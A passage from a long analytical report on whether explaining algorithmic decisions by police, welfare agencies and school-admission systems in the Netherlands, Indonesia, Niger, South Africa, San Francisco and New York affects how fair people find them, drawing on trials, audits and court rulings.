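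The police nevertheless acted on the result. They asked Nieuwenhuizen, then a doctoral researcher, to rewrite every message that advised someone not to report so that it included the reason. The new messages explained, for example, that the police system listed the web shop as trustworthy or that the buyer had not yet waited long enough to file a report. A sharp fall since then in the share of people who report against advice would be better evidence than either experiment.

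It would still not show that the explanations were good for victims. A buyer can check whether enough days have passed since the order, but not whether the police are right to trust the shop. If the shop has recently started cheating people, a convincing explanation could stop its first victims from reporting it. Every participant in the experiments got the same advice, so the results cannot show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

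Police employees were less impressed with the tool. Nieuwenhuizen, Soares and colleagues (2023) found in *ALGOPOL* that employees thought it could help by structuring information but that its advice was not relevant to their work. In a separate experiment, reported in *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust.

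Officers and survey participants probably differ because officers can compare the advice with their own experience. Someone reporting a fraud for the first time may not know what the law counts as fraud, so they learn something from the explanation. If so, people who know a lot about their own case may react more like the officers. For example, a housing applicant who knows she has waited seven years will not be persuaded by a letter from the authority clearly explaining that she has waited four.

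### Scores for streets and people

Giving fraud advice is a mild use of police software. Predictive policing programs forecast where crimes will happen or score individuals for risk, and the people affected usually have no say. A clear and truthful explanation of these programs can leave out what people would object to.

PredPol, a program used by many American police departments, forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past offences. A police chief could explain that in one sentence. But *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that PredPol predicts policing more than crime, because police are more likely to record offences where they are already looking.

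Suppose two districts each have 100 street offences a month. The police patrol the north more heavily and record 30 offences there, but only 10 in the south. A program that works from these records will rate the north three times as risky, although both districts have the same number of offences. The police then send more patrols north and record 40 offences there the next month, which seems to confirm the forecast. The chief's sentence about type, place and time is still accurate. Residents of the north could not see what was wrong without knowing how the police collect their records.

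The Los Angeles police department's predictive programs met considerable public mistrust. *Fiduciary Responsibility* (2023) blames the department for failing in its duty to the public, and argues that people are unlikely to support such programs if police departments are not thorough and honest about the benefits and risks. This is plausible, but the argument draws on one department that was not open enough, and showing that openness would have helped requires a comparison with a department that was. The paper also warns of "tech-washing", in which data makes biased policing look objective. An explanation that dwells on the data and mathematics could add to that impression.

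Sometimes an outsider discloses a rule that is itself scandalous. Testerink and colleagues describe a project in the Dutch city of Roermond that scored cars on the risk that their occupants belonged to travelling criminal gangs. Amnesty International reported that cars with Eastern European number plates got higher scores. Better wording would not have made that rule acceptable to the drivers, just as respondents in Martin and Waldman's surveys would not accept decisions based partly on race. Testerink and colleagues worry that such reports make people distrust police AI in general, but they also consider some distrust healthy in a democracy because it helps people notice abuses.

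They also explain why the police may be unable to justify some scores even if they want to. An expert who writes down which facts raise a suspect's risk can defend each choice. When software learns from officers' past risk ratings, its developer can show that it reproduces those ratings but cannot explain why they were reasonable. The officers did not know that anyone would use their ratings to train software. An agency could still tell a person which facts had raised the score, but nobody could defend the weight given to each.

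Chicago's Strategic Subject List, often called the "heat list", scored individuals. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, those responsible would not reveal the model or let people on the list challenge the factors or data behind it. If people on the list resented it, their resentment would be evidence about secrecy, but would not show whether an explanation would have calmed them or made them angrier.

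No study seems to have followed people whom the police had scored and compared those who got an explanation with those who did not. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) comes nearest in subject, but its participants were retired police officers and members of the public judging a predictive policing system. Explanations that combined text and visuals raised the retired officers' reported trust, but made no major difference to how well people's trust matched the system's trustworthiness. Similarly, fuller explanations in the credit card experiment satisfied people without helping them spot bad refusals.

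The survey evidence is also a poor guide to how a person with a high score would react. Parents apply for daycare, but police put people on lists of likely offenders without those people asking. An individual reason such as "two arrests and a shooting on your street" might sound like an accusation or a threat. It could also contain an error that the person urgently needs to correct, so giving the reason is valuable even if it makes them angrier with the police.

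Explaining software can also change how the police behave. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, an account of Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, distinguishes the communicative effect of transparency, which comes from informing people, from its disciplinary effect, which comes from organisations having to show how they use algorithms. Those organisations often improve their algorithms, which may indirectly increase trust. Nieuwenhuizen argues that an organisation that cannot explain why an algorithm reaches a decision should ask whether to use it.

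Dutch police have dropped two predictive systems in recent years. *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (NL Times, 2023) reports that they had planned to re-examine the validity of RTI-G, a tool from 2014, as part of a review of all their algorithms, but withdrew it because they doubted that it was useful. In February 2026, NL Times reported that they had also stopped using CAS, which forecast crime by area. Public pressure may have had little to do with either decision, but a force that expects to have to justify a risk score has a good reason to check whether it works.

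## What happens when welfare agencies disclose how they select people?

Unlike research on police software, research on welfare includes large randomised trials in which people got or missed out on real money. Governments in Indonesia and Niger let researchers randomly assign villages to different ways of choosing who would get a cash payment, and the researchers then asked villagers what they thought of the selection. Like the refused housing applicant, these villagers were affected by the decisions, but the trials did not compare different ways of explaining them.

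### Guessing who is poor

Governments in poor countries often cannot check incomes, because most people who might need help work informally and have no payslips. Many use a proxy means test instead, a formula that estimates how poor a household is from facts a visitor can see or easily verify.

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Indonesian government built a formula for choosing which households would receive money. Officials used existing surveys of what households owned and consumed to calculate, separately for each district, how strongly each of 49 facts was associated with higher or lower consumption. These facts included the type of roof, the household head's job, and whether the household had a television or motorbike. Surveyors then went door to door recording the same facts, and a computer used them to estimate each household's consumption.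 The households with the lowest estimates got the money, up to a quota fixed in advance.

An invented formula shows the arithmetic for one family.

| What the surveyor records | Effect on estimated consumption per person (rupiah a month) |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 300,000 |
| Brick walls | +50,000 |
| Television | +40,000 |
| Motorbike | +80,000 |
| Three children | −90,000 |
| Estimate | 380,000 |

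If the quota runs out at 320,000, the family gets nothing. An official could itemise the 380,000 estimate in a letter, as the housing authority itemised its points. But the housing applicant's points are the decision itself, while the 380,000 is a guess about something the family knows better than the government does. If the father fell ill last month and they now live on 250,000, they can find every line of the letter correct and still know that the total is wrong. On average, the Indonesian formulas accounted for only 48 percent of the variation in consumption, so large errors were common.

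### A string and a stack of cards

The Indonesian government had good reason to worry about the legitimacy of its national cash programme, which paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. Anger over the lists of recipients was so widespread that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

Alatas and colleagues ran the trial in 640 neighbourhoods averaging 54 households each. In a third of them, the government chose recipients by formula. In another third, residents chose them at a meeting. In the rest, residents ranked all the households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom. Each chosen household got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, or slightly more than a labourer's daily wage.

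At the meetings, a facilitator asked residents what distinguished poor households from better-off ones, then hung a string from wall to wall and labelled one end "most well-off" and the other "poorest". The facilitator read household names from shuffled cards, and residents agreed on where to hang each card. The ranking took about an hour and forty minutes, and 45 percent of households sent someone.

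Residents complained 60 percent less where they had held a meeting than where the government had used the formula. They also wanted fewer changes to the list and were much more satisfied with the process, and staff had less trouble handing out the money. The survey answers support the complaint counts, which would be weak evidence alone because people may hesitate to challenge neighbours who have just ranked them in public. The complaint cards were also anonymous, which should reduce that hesitation.

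The meetings achieved this even though their error rate, by the government's own measure, was 3 percentage points higher than the formula's. That rate counts both poor households left out and better-off ones included. But the meetings did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents defined poverty differently from the government. Residents cared about whether a household could earn, and they considered a widow poorer than other people who consumed the same amount. The rankings from the meetings matched residents' private rankings of one another and their ratings of their own situation more closely than the formula's rankings did.

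Explaining the formula may not win people over. Residents given a clear explanation would learn that the government estimates what a household consumes, but many of them would rather it count the household's chances of earning a living. Those who had suspected a computer error would realize that they disagree with the policy itself.

The meetings also changed several things at once. Residents heard the criteria, argued about individual cases, controlled the result and ended up with a list closer to their own idea of need. Thibaut and Walker would credit the chance to speak, and Esaiasson and colleagues would probably credit the more agreeable result. The trial cannot show which of them is right, or how residents would have reacted if someone had explained a formula to them.

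### Trusting the formula more than the neighbours

A later trial in Niger did not find the same preference for local selection. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, studied a national programme that paid poor households in 318 villages about $20 a month for two years. They randomly assigned each village to a proxy means test, to a second formula that predicted which households would run short of food, or to selection by residents.

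In the villages where residents chose the recipients, an assembly formed three committees of five people: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one mixed group of other villagers. Each committee sorted cards for the households onto a red, yellow and green board, and the programme averaged the three rankings.

Villagers considered all three methods fairly legitimate, with little difference between them. Those who were not selected tended to prefer the formulas, even though villagers overall thought the committees slightly more accurate than the proxy means test. Almost half of respondents said committee members might try to benefit themselves, and Premand and Schnitzer found that some members did try to manipulate the process.

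The two trials differed in ways that could explain the different results. A Nigerien household stood to gain about 160 times as much as an Indonesian one, so villagers had more reason to fear favouritism. In half of the Indonesian neighbourhoods that held meetings, facilitators invited everyone, whereas fifteen people ranked the households in a Nigerien village. In the Nigerien villages, 85 percent of households fell below the national poverty line. When neighbours are almost equally poor, a committee's choice between them may look more like favouritism than a formula's would. Premand and Schnitzer did not test any of these explanations.

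Both results are relevant to the human-automation fairness gap, which survey researchers usually measure by comparing a machine with an anonymous official. People in Niger, however, compared a formula with neighbours they knew, some of whom they distrusted.

As in the Swedish experiments, the result mattered much more than the procedure. Recipients saw the selection as far more legitimate than other villagers did, although the two groups differed only slightly on how accurate they thought it was. This suggests that people can believe a list is mostly accurate and still resent being left off it.

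The programme in Niger also presented each list to the village for approval, and villagers confirmed over 99 percent of the selected households. Premand and Schnitzer do not treat this as proof of consent, because reports from the field suggested that people were reluctant to disagree openly with a list that officials had presented. A housing authority that consulted applicants on its points rule and heard no objections could easily mistake silence for approval.

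Karlan and Thuysbaert, in *Targeting Ultra Poor Households in Honduras and Peru*, note that proxy means tests typically lack transparency, which could lead to accusations of favouritism or incompetence and undermine a programme's legitimacy. The people left out in Niger still preferred the formulas, so opacity is not always the decisive problem. No trial seems to have explained a formula in some villages but not others and compared how legitimate people found the selection. Researchers could add this comparison cheaply to the next trial by using the same formula everywhere and varying only the leaflet.

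### What a truthful explanation teaches people to hide

An agency that explains a proxy means test also shows people how to manipulate the result. Suppose an official writes to the family with the motorbike, "Without the motorbike, we would have estimated your consumption at 300,000 rupiah and you would have received the payment." This counterfactual explanation is true, but the family could respond by leaving the motorbike at a cousin's house before the next survey.

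Because the number of payments is fixed, in a neighbourhood of 54 households with money for about 16, each family that gets onto the list by hiding something takes the place of a family that answered honestly. Hiding assets also makes the formula less accurate. Officials included motorbikes because people who owned them tended to consume more, but once enough owners hide theirs, reporting no motorbike is no longer a sign of poverty.

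Premand and Schnitzer cite research by Camacho and Conover (2011) showing that people manipulated some systems based on proxy means tests over time. That research doesn't show how much of the manipulation came from disclosure, because people can also work out a rule by comparing who got paid. In Niger, surveyors recorded each household's facts before the researchers had decided which villages would use a formula, so households had little opportunity to game it. An agency that surveys the same households every few years can't rely on this safeguard.

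The danger of disclosure depends on whether the published facts are the grounds for the decision or only clues. The housing authority gives points for medical need because it wants to house people with medical needs, and its adviser checks them. An applicant who learns the rule can't gain much without lying to a doctor or being ill. The Indonesian government uses motorbikes only as a sign of how much people consume, and people can remove that sign without changing their consumption. Agencies can therefore disclose a points rule in full at little risk, but have a real reason to keep the weights in a proxy means test secret.

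An agency could send each family the facts the surveyor recorded, but not the weights the formula gives them. The family could then correct the record, for example by reporting that it sold its motorbike last year. In the British credit card experiment, people who got a plain list of the facts on file were at least as good at judging the lender's decisions as those who learned how the algorithm worked. A list like this reveals the least about the formula, but families can't tell from it how much a correction would matter.

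People can still manipulate selection when there is no formula. Some committee members in Niger tried to manipulate the ranking, and they did not need to know any weights to do so. The programme limited the damage by using three separate committees and discarding a committee's ranking of a household when it differed widely from the other two.

### Rotterdam opens its files

The case for secrecy looks strongest when an agency is searching for fraud. Dutch cities must periodically re-examine people on *bijstand*, a long-term benefit for those who can work but have no job, and may choose whom to check. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a machine-learning model that Rotterdam used to make this choice. In 2019 the model led to 22 percent of the city's fraud investigations.

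The public learned from auditors about the model Rotterdam's welfare department used to select people. In 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit reported that the department had not been open enough with the recipients affected by the model and had not clearly assigned responsibility for the system as a whole. The city stopped using the model that year. Two years later, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained and published the code, the model and the training data. It found that the model performed poorly and flagged people from vulnerable groups much more often than expected. Buszydlik and colleagues name migrants and single mothers among those groups.

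A flagged recipient who got an accurate explanation might therefore have become angrier, and with good reason. Grimmelikhuijsen's Dutch respondents read about an invented suspicion of welfare fraud and could judge the explanation calmly. A single mother facing a real investigation would want to know why the city kept choosing people like her, and she could not learn that from her own case. Outsiders found the pattern only when they could test the model on many people.

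Explaining individual scores would not have removed the cause of the bias either. Buszydlik and colleagues say it probably came from the training data, because officials had earlier chosen whom to investigate using their own judgement and may have looked at some groups too often. They identified five types of hazard in the system and concluded that explanation techniques could address only a small part of them. Several of the most serious would have remained even if the model had been simple enough for anyone to follow.

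Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Its openness brought it detailed bad publicity that more secretive cities avoided. An official in another city could reasonably conclude that disclosure reduces trust in an agency, and might be right in the short run. But readers who trust the secretive cities more as a result are making a mistake, because they know less about those cities.

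### "Alternative income source identified"

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) gave people a reason, at least nominally, each time it refused them the Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant began in May 2020 as emergency support for working-age adults without enough to live on, and by 2024 it paid 370 rand a month. SASSA took applications online and checked them automatically.

*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), in which the North Gauteng High Court later ruled against the government, describes the checks. The regulations call them a proxy means test, though they look for money rather than possessions. SASSA checked each applicant against official records, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked banks how much money had come into the applicant's account that month. If it was more than 624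 rand, SASSA refused the grant. Where the bank information and the official records conflicted, SASSA relied on the bank information.

Applicants then saw a short standard message. SAPeople, a news site for South Africans, published SASSA's list of these messages and their meanings. "Alternative income source identified" meant that the applicant's bank account had received more money than the income threshold allowed. According to The Mercury's *SASSA explains how to appeal declined R370 SRD grant applications* (2025), this was one of the most common reasons for refusal.

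The message is more informative than an empty explanation, because people learn from it that the problem is money rather than, say, their age. But it gives SASSA's conclusion without the fact behind it. A woman with no income might receive 700 rand from her sister to pay for a relative's funeral and spend none of it on herself. If SASSA told her that it had identified an alternative income source, she might spend days wondering what it was. A proper individual reason would be "Your bank reported deposits of 700 rand in August, and we count all deposits as income." She would then recognise the deposit and see that her objection was to the rule.

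The procedure offered an explanation and an appeal, but she still could not have done much with them. She had 90 days to appeal online, and the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence she had not provided with her application. The application form accepted only the answers it asked for. A letter from the funeral parlour would have settled the matter, but she could not submit one.

The applicants in the court case, a think tank called the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, argued that this was common. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), they put the rate of wrongful exclusion through database errors at 33 percent and said that 99 percent of appeals failed. These are the campaigners' figures, but the first is close to an estimate they had cited to the High Court, from a 2021 report by university researchers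 and the National Treasury's own social policy team. The report suggested that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, partly because the employment data was one to two years old.

Even if the appeals figure is right, it is almost no evidence of whether the refusals were correct, because a reviewer who is allowed to look only at the original information will usually reach the original decision. A minister could still cite it as proof that the system was accurate.

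### What the court struck down

The High Court ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. Judge Leonard Twala accepted that an agency spending public money needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these ones shut out people who were entitled to the grant. The order declared several of the rules unconstitutional and invalid:

- the rule that people could apply only online;
- the checks against official databases, which both sides accepted were unreliable because the government did not keep them up to date;
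- the bank check, which took no account of why someone had paid the money;
- the ban on new evidence in appeals, which the government had conceded was too narrow;
- the 624-rand income limit and the 370-rand grant, which had not kept up with prices.

The court also defined "income" as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Under that definition, the funeral money was not income. SASSA's message to the woman who held it correctly reported a deposit but falsely called it income.

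The case concerned the rules, and Twala did not rule that SASSA had failed to explain itself. The outcome would have been much the same if every refusal had come with a clear letter. Twala also upheld two application questions that the campaigners had called irrelevant, about how people met their basic needs and how much money they had received.

The judge also concluded that the government had set up the checks partly to save money by keeping eligible people out. The Treasury denied this and argued that the bank check was the most reliable way to exclude people who did not qualify. It warned that counting only regular payments would add as much as 60 billion rand a year to the cost. The government estimated that more than 18 million people were eligible but had budgeted for at most 10.5 million.

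On the court's reading, an honest purpose explanation would have been "We check your bank account to find out whether you need help, and because we cannot afford to pay everyone who does." No agency is likely to send that, but SASSA could truthfully have said that the check protected public money from fraud, and most applicants would probably have found this acceptable. Purpose explanations did well in the experiments on declined purchases, where customers had no way to find out whether the stated purpose was the main one. In South Africa, the budget's role in the check became public only through a lawsuit.

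The government's own record made the bank check hard to defend. In a 2020 statement, SASSA agreed to reconsider the check, which affected about 1.9 million previous recipients it had refused in August. It also said that the Auditor General had found about 30,000 recipients who did not qualify. The two figures are not directly comparable, since some of the 1.9 million may have had other income. Regulations in April 2022 nevertheless made the bank information decisive.

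Many people who lost out in 2022 were never refused, so there was no decision to explain to them. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, when the new regulations took effect, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69 percent of applications in both months, so the whole drop in approvals came from people not applying, though some may not have got round to it by the end of April. Explaining refusals does not reach people who never complete an application, such as someone who has no smartphone and gives up on the form.

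None of this measures perceived legitimacy directly. The court had sworn statements from people the checks had excluded, but no survey, so the case cannot show how most refused applicants felt or whether better messages would have changed their minds. It does show what a stated reason can hide when the recipient cannot see the data or respond.

### Still waiting for judgment

The Department of Social Development announced that it disagreed with the judgment and would appeal (*Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement*). Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because he thought the case complex and serious enough for the Supreme Court of Appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*).

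That court heard the appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks were enough help. The Treasury now put the cost of expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered at up to 139 billion rand a year. The court also admitted the Global Center on AI Governance, a research group, as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers expertise. In Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), the centre's lawyers argue that automated decisions without transparency and accountability can unfairly limit constitutional rights, so the judges may also address explanation.

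By 25 November 2026 the court had not delivered its judgment. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people were receiving the grant and that the government had extended it until March 2028. The department has put off a permanent replacement until the court rules.

In its statement *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) accuses the Treasury of using budget conditions to push SASSA into applying similar bank and database checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. The institute is a party to the case and has an interest in putting this strongly. If it is right, millions more people could soon be trying to work out which deposit was counted as income.

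### The wrong reason on file

The recorded reason for a decision can also be plainly wrong even when the decision isn't automated. In New Zealand, people on low incomes can ask the Ministry of Social Development for a grant to buy food. Hickey's opinion piece *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses documents obtained by the broadcaster 1News. They show that over six years, staff refused thousands of food grants and recorded the reason that food was "not an essential need".

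The ministry said that staff had picked the wrong code and that the refusals themselves were not necessarily mistaken. This is quite possible, since a caseworker who must choose from a list of standard reasons may pick the nearest one when none fits.

Hickey asks how the record looks to someone who is hungry and has nowhere else to turn. Her account doesn't establish how many applicants saw the code at the time, so the damage may have come mainly from the news reports. Either way, the code made it look like ministry policy that hungry people did not need to eat, though nobody meant that. Even a refusal without a reason would have done less harm.

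The wrong code also misleads the agency. A manager trying to learn why so many people were being refused food would have found thousands of entries that gave no true reason. If the ministry later trained software on those files, the software could learn to produce the same sentence. SASSA's standard messages carry a similar risk, because the same phrase can cover both a database match and a deposit from a sister, while sounding like a finding about the applicant's income.

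## What happens when families are told how school places or grades were computed?

A family refused a school place knows its own application but not what other families asked for, and the result depends on both. This differs from a welfare refusal, where the applicant may not know which facts the agency counted against her.

Many cities assign school places centrally. Each family submits one list of schools in order of preference. Each school sorts its applicants into priority groups, for example with siblings of current pupils at the top, and a lottery number decides the order within each group. A computer tries each child at the first school on the family's list. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants and rejects the rest. The computer then tries the rejected children at their next choice, and a school may drop a child it was keeping if a higher-ranked child applies.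 This procedure, called deferred acceptance, ends when every child has a place or has no schools left to try.

### Three pupils and three places

In an invented town, the schools Park, River and Hill have one place each.

| Pupil | Order of preference | Sibling at a school | Lottery number (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Park, River, Hill | Park | 3 |
| Ben | Park, River, Hill | None | 2 |
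| Cara | River, Park, Hill | None | 1 |

The computer tries Amira and Ben at Park and Cara at River. Park keeps Amira because of her sibling, although Ben has the better number. Ben moves on to River, which keeps Cara because her number beats his. He ends up at Hill, his last choice. The town could truthfully write to his family:

> "Park had one place and gave it to a pupil with a sibling there. River had one place and gave it to a pupil with lottery number 1. Ben's number was 2. With number 1, he would have got River. Putting River first on his list would not have changed the result."

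The final sentence may be the most reassuring, because it tells the family that Ben lost nothing by listing the schools honestly. Under deferred acceptance that is true for everyone, provided that families can list as many schools as they like. The counterfactual about number 1 is accurate, but the family can't act on it because nobody can improve a lottery number. The mother in the German daycare vignette, by contrast, could have considered centres further away.

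The family can check the claim about River only if it knows Ben's number and the number of the last pupil River admitted (the cut-off). *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* shows that applicants can verify their own results if the authority publishes cut-offs, and reports a laboratory experiment that supports the idea.

### San Francisco's "lottery"

San Francisco's school-matching algorithm lost public support despite its good theoretical properties. The school district adopted it in 2011, partly to reduce racial segregation. Families could rank as many schools as they liked. The method differed from deferred acceptance, but it also gave families nothing to gain by misstating their preferences. In December 2018 the Board of Education found that segregation had increased and that many parents were dissatisfied, and it voted to design a replacement.

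Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, looked for the reasons in 128 Reddit posts, 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017 and interviews with 13 parents. They argue that the designers assumed families would accept an assignment as fair once the algorithm's logic was explained to them.

The San Francisco case did not properly test that assumption, because none of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly or entirely random, although it used chance only to break ties. One said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Another had heard from some parents to list as many schools as possible and from others that listing only two would improve the odds, though a short list could not have helped.

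Unhappy families mostly tried to change the result rather than understand it. They entered further rounds, went back to the enrolment office repeatedly, or left the public schools. One parent stayed calm after the first round but began to doubt the system when the second assigned the same school. A letter like the one to Ben's family might have prevented some of that doubt.

In 2017, 96 percent of children who had priority because they lived near the lowest-scoring schools got their first choice, compared with 58 percent of other children. The complaints probably came mostly from families without priority, since all 12 households that gave the researchers their details included a parent with a university degree. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they heard too little from low-income, Black and Hispanic families.

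A better explanation would not have reduced segregation, because families of different races and incomes tended to list different schools and the algorithm, as designed, assigned them to schools they had listed. The board had good reason to reject that outcome however well parents understood it. But Robertson and colleagues found that parents most wanted the algorithm's workings explained in terms of their chance of getting a particular school.

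### New York releases the numbers

New York City has gradually told families how it computes school places, mostly because parents demanded it. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (Marian, 2023) describes the campaign, in which Marian, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, took part.

During the pandemic, the city replaced academic selection with lotteries at all middle schools and some selective high schools. Many families chose schools based on the old odds. In 2021, about 7 percent of high-school applicants, close to 5,000 children, were not offered a place at any of the 12 schools they could list. In one Manhattan district, the share was 18 percent.

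When parents asked for their children's lottery numbers, the education department refused, partly on the grounds that families could not understand them. Parents then filed requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the department relented. In 2022 it put the numbers on the application website a week before the deadline, and the next season it showed them from the start.

Each number is a string of 32 digits and letters. Marian worked out that the system sorts these strings by comparing characters from left to right, with the digits 0 to 9 before the letters a to f. Each character has 16 possible values, so the first two divide the applicants into 256 equal bands. A number starting with "dc" has 220 bands ahead of it (13 × 16 + 12), or about 86 percent of applicants.

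A lottery number has limited use without the schools' cut-offs, which the department would not release. Marian asked parents to submit the first two characters of their child's number and the child's results. Replies came from 136 high-school families in 2021, 253 in 2022 and 647 by May 2023. For each school, the worst number that had won a place and the best number that had missed one gave a range for the cut-off.

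The results showed that some published criteria mattered little. One sought-after high school had given every essay the maximum score, so only applicants with numbers in roughly the best quarter got in. At another, hundreds of children wrote essays although the school had almost no places for pupils in their group. The information mainly helped better-off families, since 7 to 9 percent of the pupils in the survey came from low-income families, compared with about 72 percent of applicants.

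By comparing numbers, parents also exposed mistakes. The department had promised a fresh lottery number for each waiting list, but in July 2022 it confirmed parents' suspicion that some schools' lists had reused the old ones. Some parents found that cancelling and restarting an application produced a new number, which would have let people keep drawing numbers until they got a good one. Anyone who trusted the lottery less after learning this had good reason to.

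Marian argues that secrecy was the main cause of mistrust. Parents on internet forums suspected that the long strings contained information about a child's school or background. She may well be right, but she did not measure trust before and after the release. Her evidence shows that families wanted and used the information, since they asked her to run the survey again in 2023. She was still collecting results in *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results* (2025).

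The city now explains far more. NYC Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* includes the line of code that generates the numbers, which uses no information about the child. That should answer the suspicion on the forums, at least for parents who can read code and believe the city uses this code. The page also explains why a child's position in the queue can mislead. A child who is 75th of 100 applicants to a school may effectively be 45th, because 30 of those ahead may get places at schools they prefer.

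Some parents also object to using one random number for every school, because they think it dooms a child with a bad draw. Marian replies that separate draws would leave the chance of getting no offer about the same and slightly lower the chance of getting a first choice. Amsterdam used a separate draw for each school, and Hulsbergen (2016), in *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission*, reports that this led to a public outcry from parents. Separate draws can leave two children each holding the place the other wanted. Either method leaves some families with a grievance, and explaining well why one was chosen will probably not console those who lost.

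In 2024 New York City began predicting each applicant's chances of an offer. Chalkbeat (2024), an education news site, reported that officials defined a high chance as 99 percent, a medium chance as about 50 percent and a low chance as about 1 percent. According to NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, economists re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times with small changes and counted how often each kind of pupil got an offer. Like the housing applicant's counterfactual, the prediction can be wrong if other people apply differently this year.

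Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) describes an early error in the tool that affected predictions for only two schools. The city still had to extend the deadline for everyone, because families said the error could have affected how they ranked other schools. Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, note complaints that the tool's coarse categories are confusing and may undermine trust in the predictions.

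Knowing the numbers has helped families plan but hasn't made them much happier with the system. Gould's (2026) *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'* follows a Brooklyn mother, Cathy Griffith, who learned that 86 percent of applicants were ahead of her daughter. Griffith toured 27 schools in six weeks, and she stopped asking what she wanted in a school and started asking, "What schools can she get into?" This is one family's account, but secrecy can't be the cause of her frustration, because she knew how bad the odds were.

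### Learning the odds before the deadline

Researchers in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, have tested whether telling applicants their chances of admission in advance improves their placements. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of this research, describes work by Arteaga and colleagues on platforms that sent applicants warnings, based on the applications received so far, while they could still change their lists. The warnings significantly reduced the share of children left without a place and led to places at schools that did more to raise pupils' results.

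The review also covers a nationwide Chilean experiment in which Agte and colleagues added information about the quality of nearby schools. Pupils got into better schools, and the gap between richer and poorer pupils closed. In Chilean college admissions, personal predictions reduced application mistakes and helped people at risk of getting no place.

These trials are stronger evidence than the New York case because they compared applicants who got the information with similar applicants who did not. Applicants could also act on what they learned. If Ben's family had known in advance that he was unlikely to get Park or River, it could have visited Hill or looked for a fourth school. But the results show where children ended up, not whether their families thought the system was fair. If acceptance depends mostly on the outcome, as it did in the Swedish experiments, advance warnings could raise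 perceived legitimacy simply because fewer families would get a bad outcome.

Some of the Chilean researchers have links to the systems they study. In *Information Frictions and Application Mistakes*, Tomás Larroucau and Ignacio Rios disclose that they helped design the college assignment process, and Christopher Neilson discloses that he runs a company with education ministry contracts. *A Decade of Centralized School Choice in Chile* credits the country's school choice system with raising match rates and making allocation more rule-based, but notes that the policy debate continues.

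Theorists have found cases where revealing lottery numbers makes the overall result worse. Suppose two pupils may each apply to only one school, and Park and River have one place each. Ana slightly prefers Park, valuing it at 51 points and River at 49. Leo values Park at 90 and River at 10. If neither knows the lottery numbers, Ana does best to apply to River, where she will have no rival, and Leo gets Park. The total is 49 + 90 = 139 points. If the numbers are public and Ana's is better, she gets Park and Leo gets River, and the total is 51 + 10 = 61.

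Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, prove that effects like this can outweigh the benefits of disclosure, and their simulations suggest that the problem persists when pupils can list more schools. They don't show how often it happens in real cities. New York has since removed its 12-school limit, which should make the problem less serious there. Still, a city that publishes lottery numbers could gain trust but assign places slightly less well.

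Knowing the odds also affects how hard families look for a suitable school. In Artemov and Pan's laboratory experiment, three students competed for school A, which had one place worth 30 Australian dollars. School B had room for everyone and was worth either 40 or 10 dollars to each student, with equal probability. Students could pay to find out what school B was worth to them.

A student with top priority who does not pay to learn B's value will choose A and get 30. If she pays, she will choose B if it is worth 40 and A if not, and get 35 on average, minus the fee. For a student at the back of the queue, the information is worthless if the others both choose A, because she will get B anyway. So in theory, telling students only roughly where they stand can keep more of them searching, which spreads demand across schools.

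In the experiment, full disclosure worked best, followed by rough information and then secrecy. People made fewer mistakes when they knew exactly where they stood. Even then, they did not always respond sensibly to the chances they were given, so a city that publishes percentages may also have to help families use them. Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice*, found that parents whose children applied to competitive school tracks chose cautiously even when a bolder choice was likely to succeed. Clear information about the risk might have encouraged some of them to aim higher.

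### Published criteria in France

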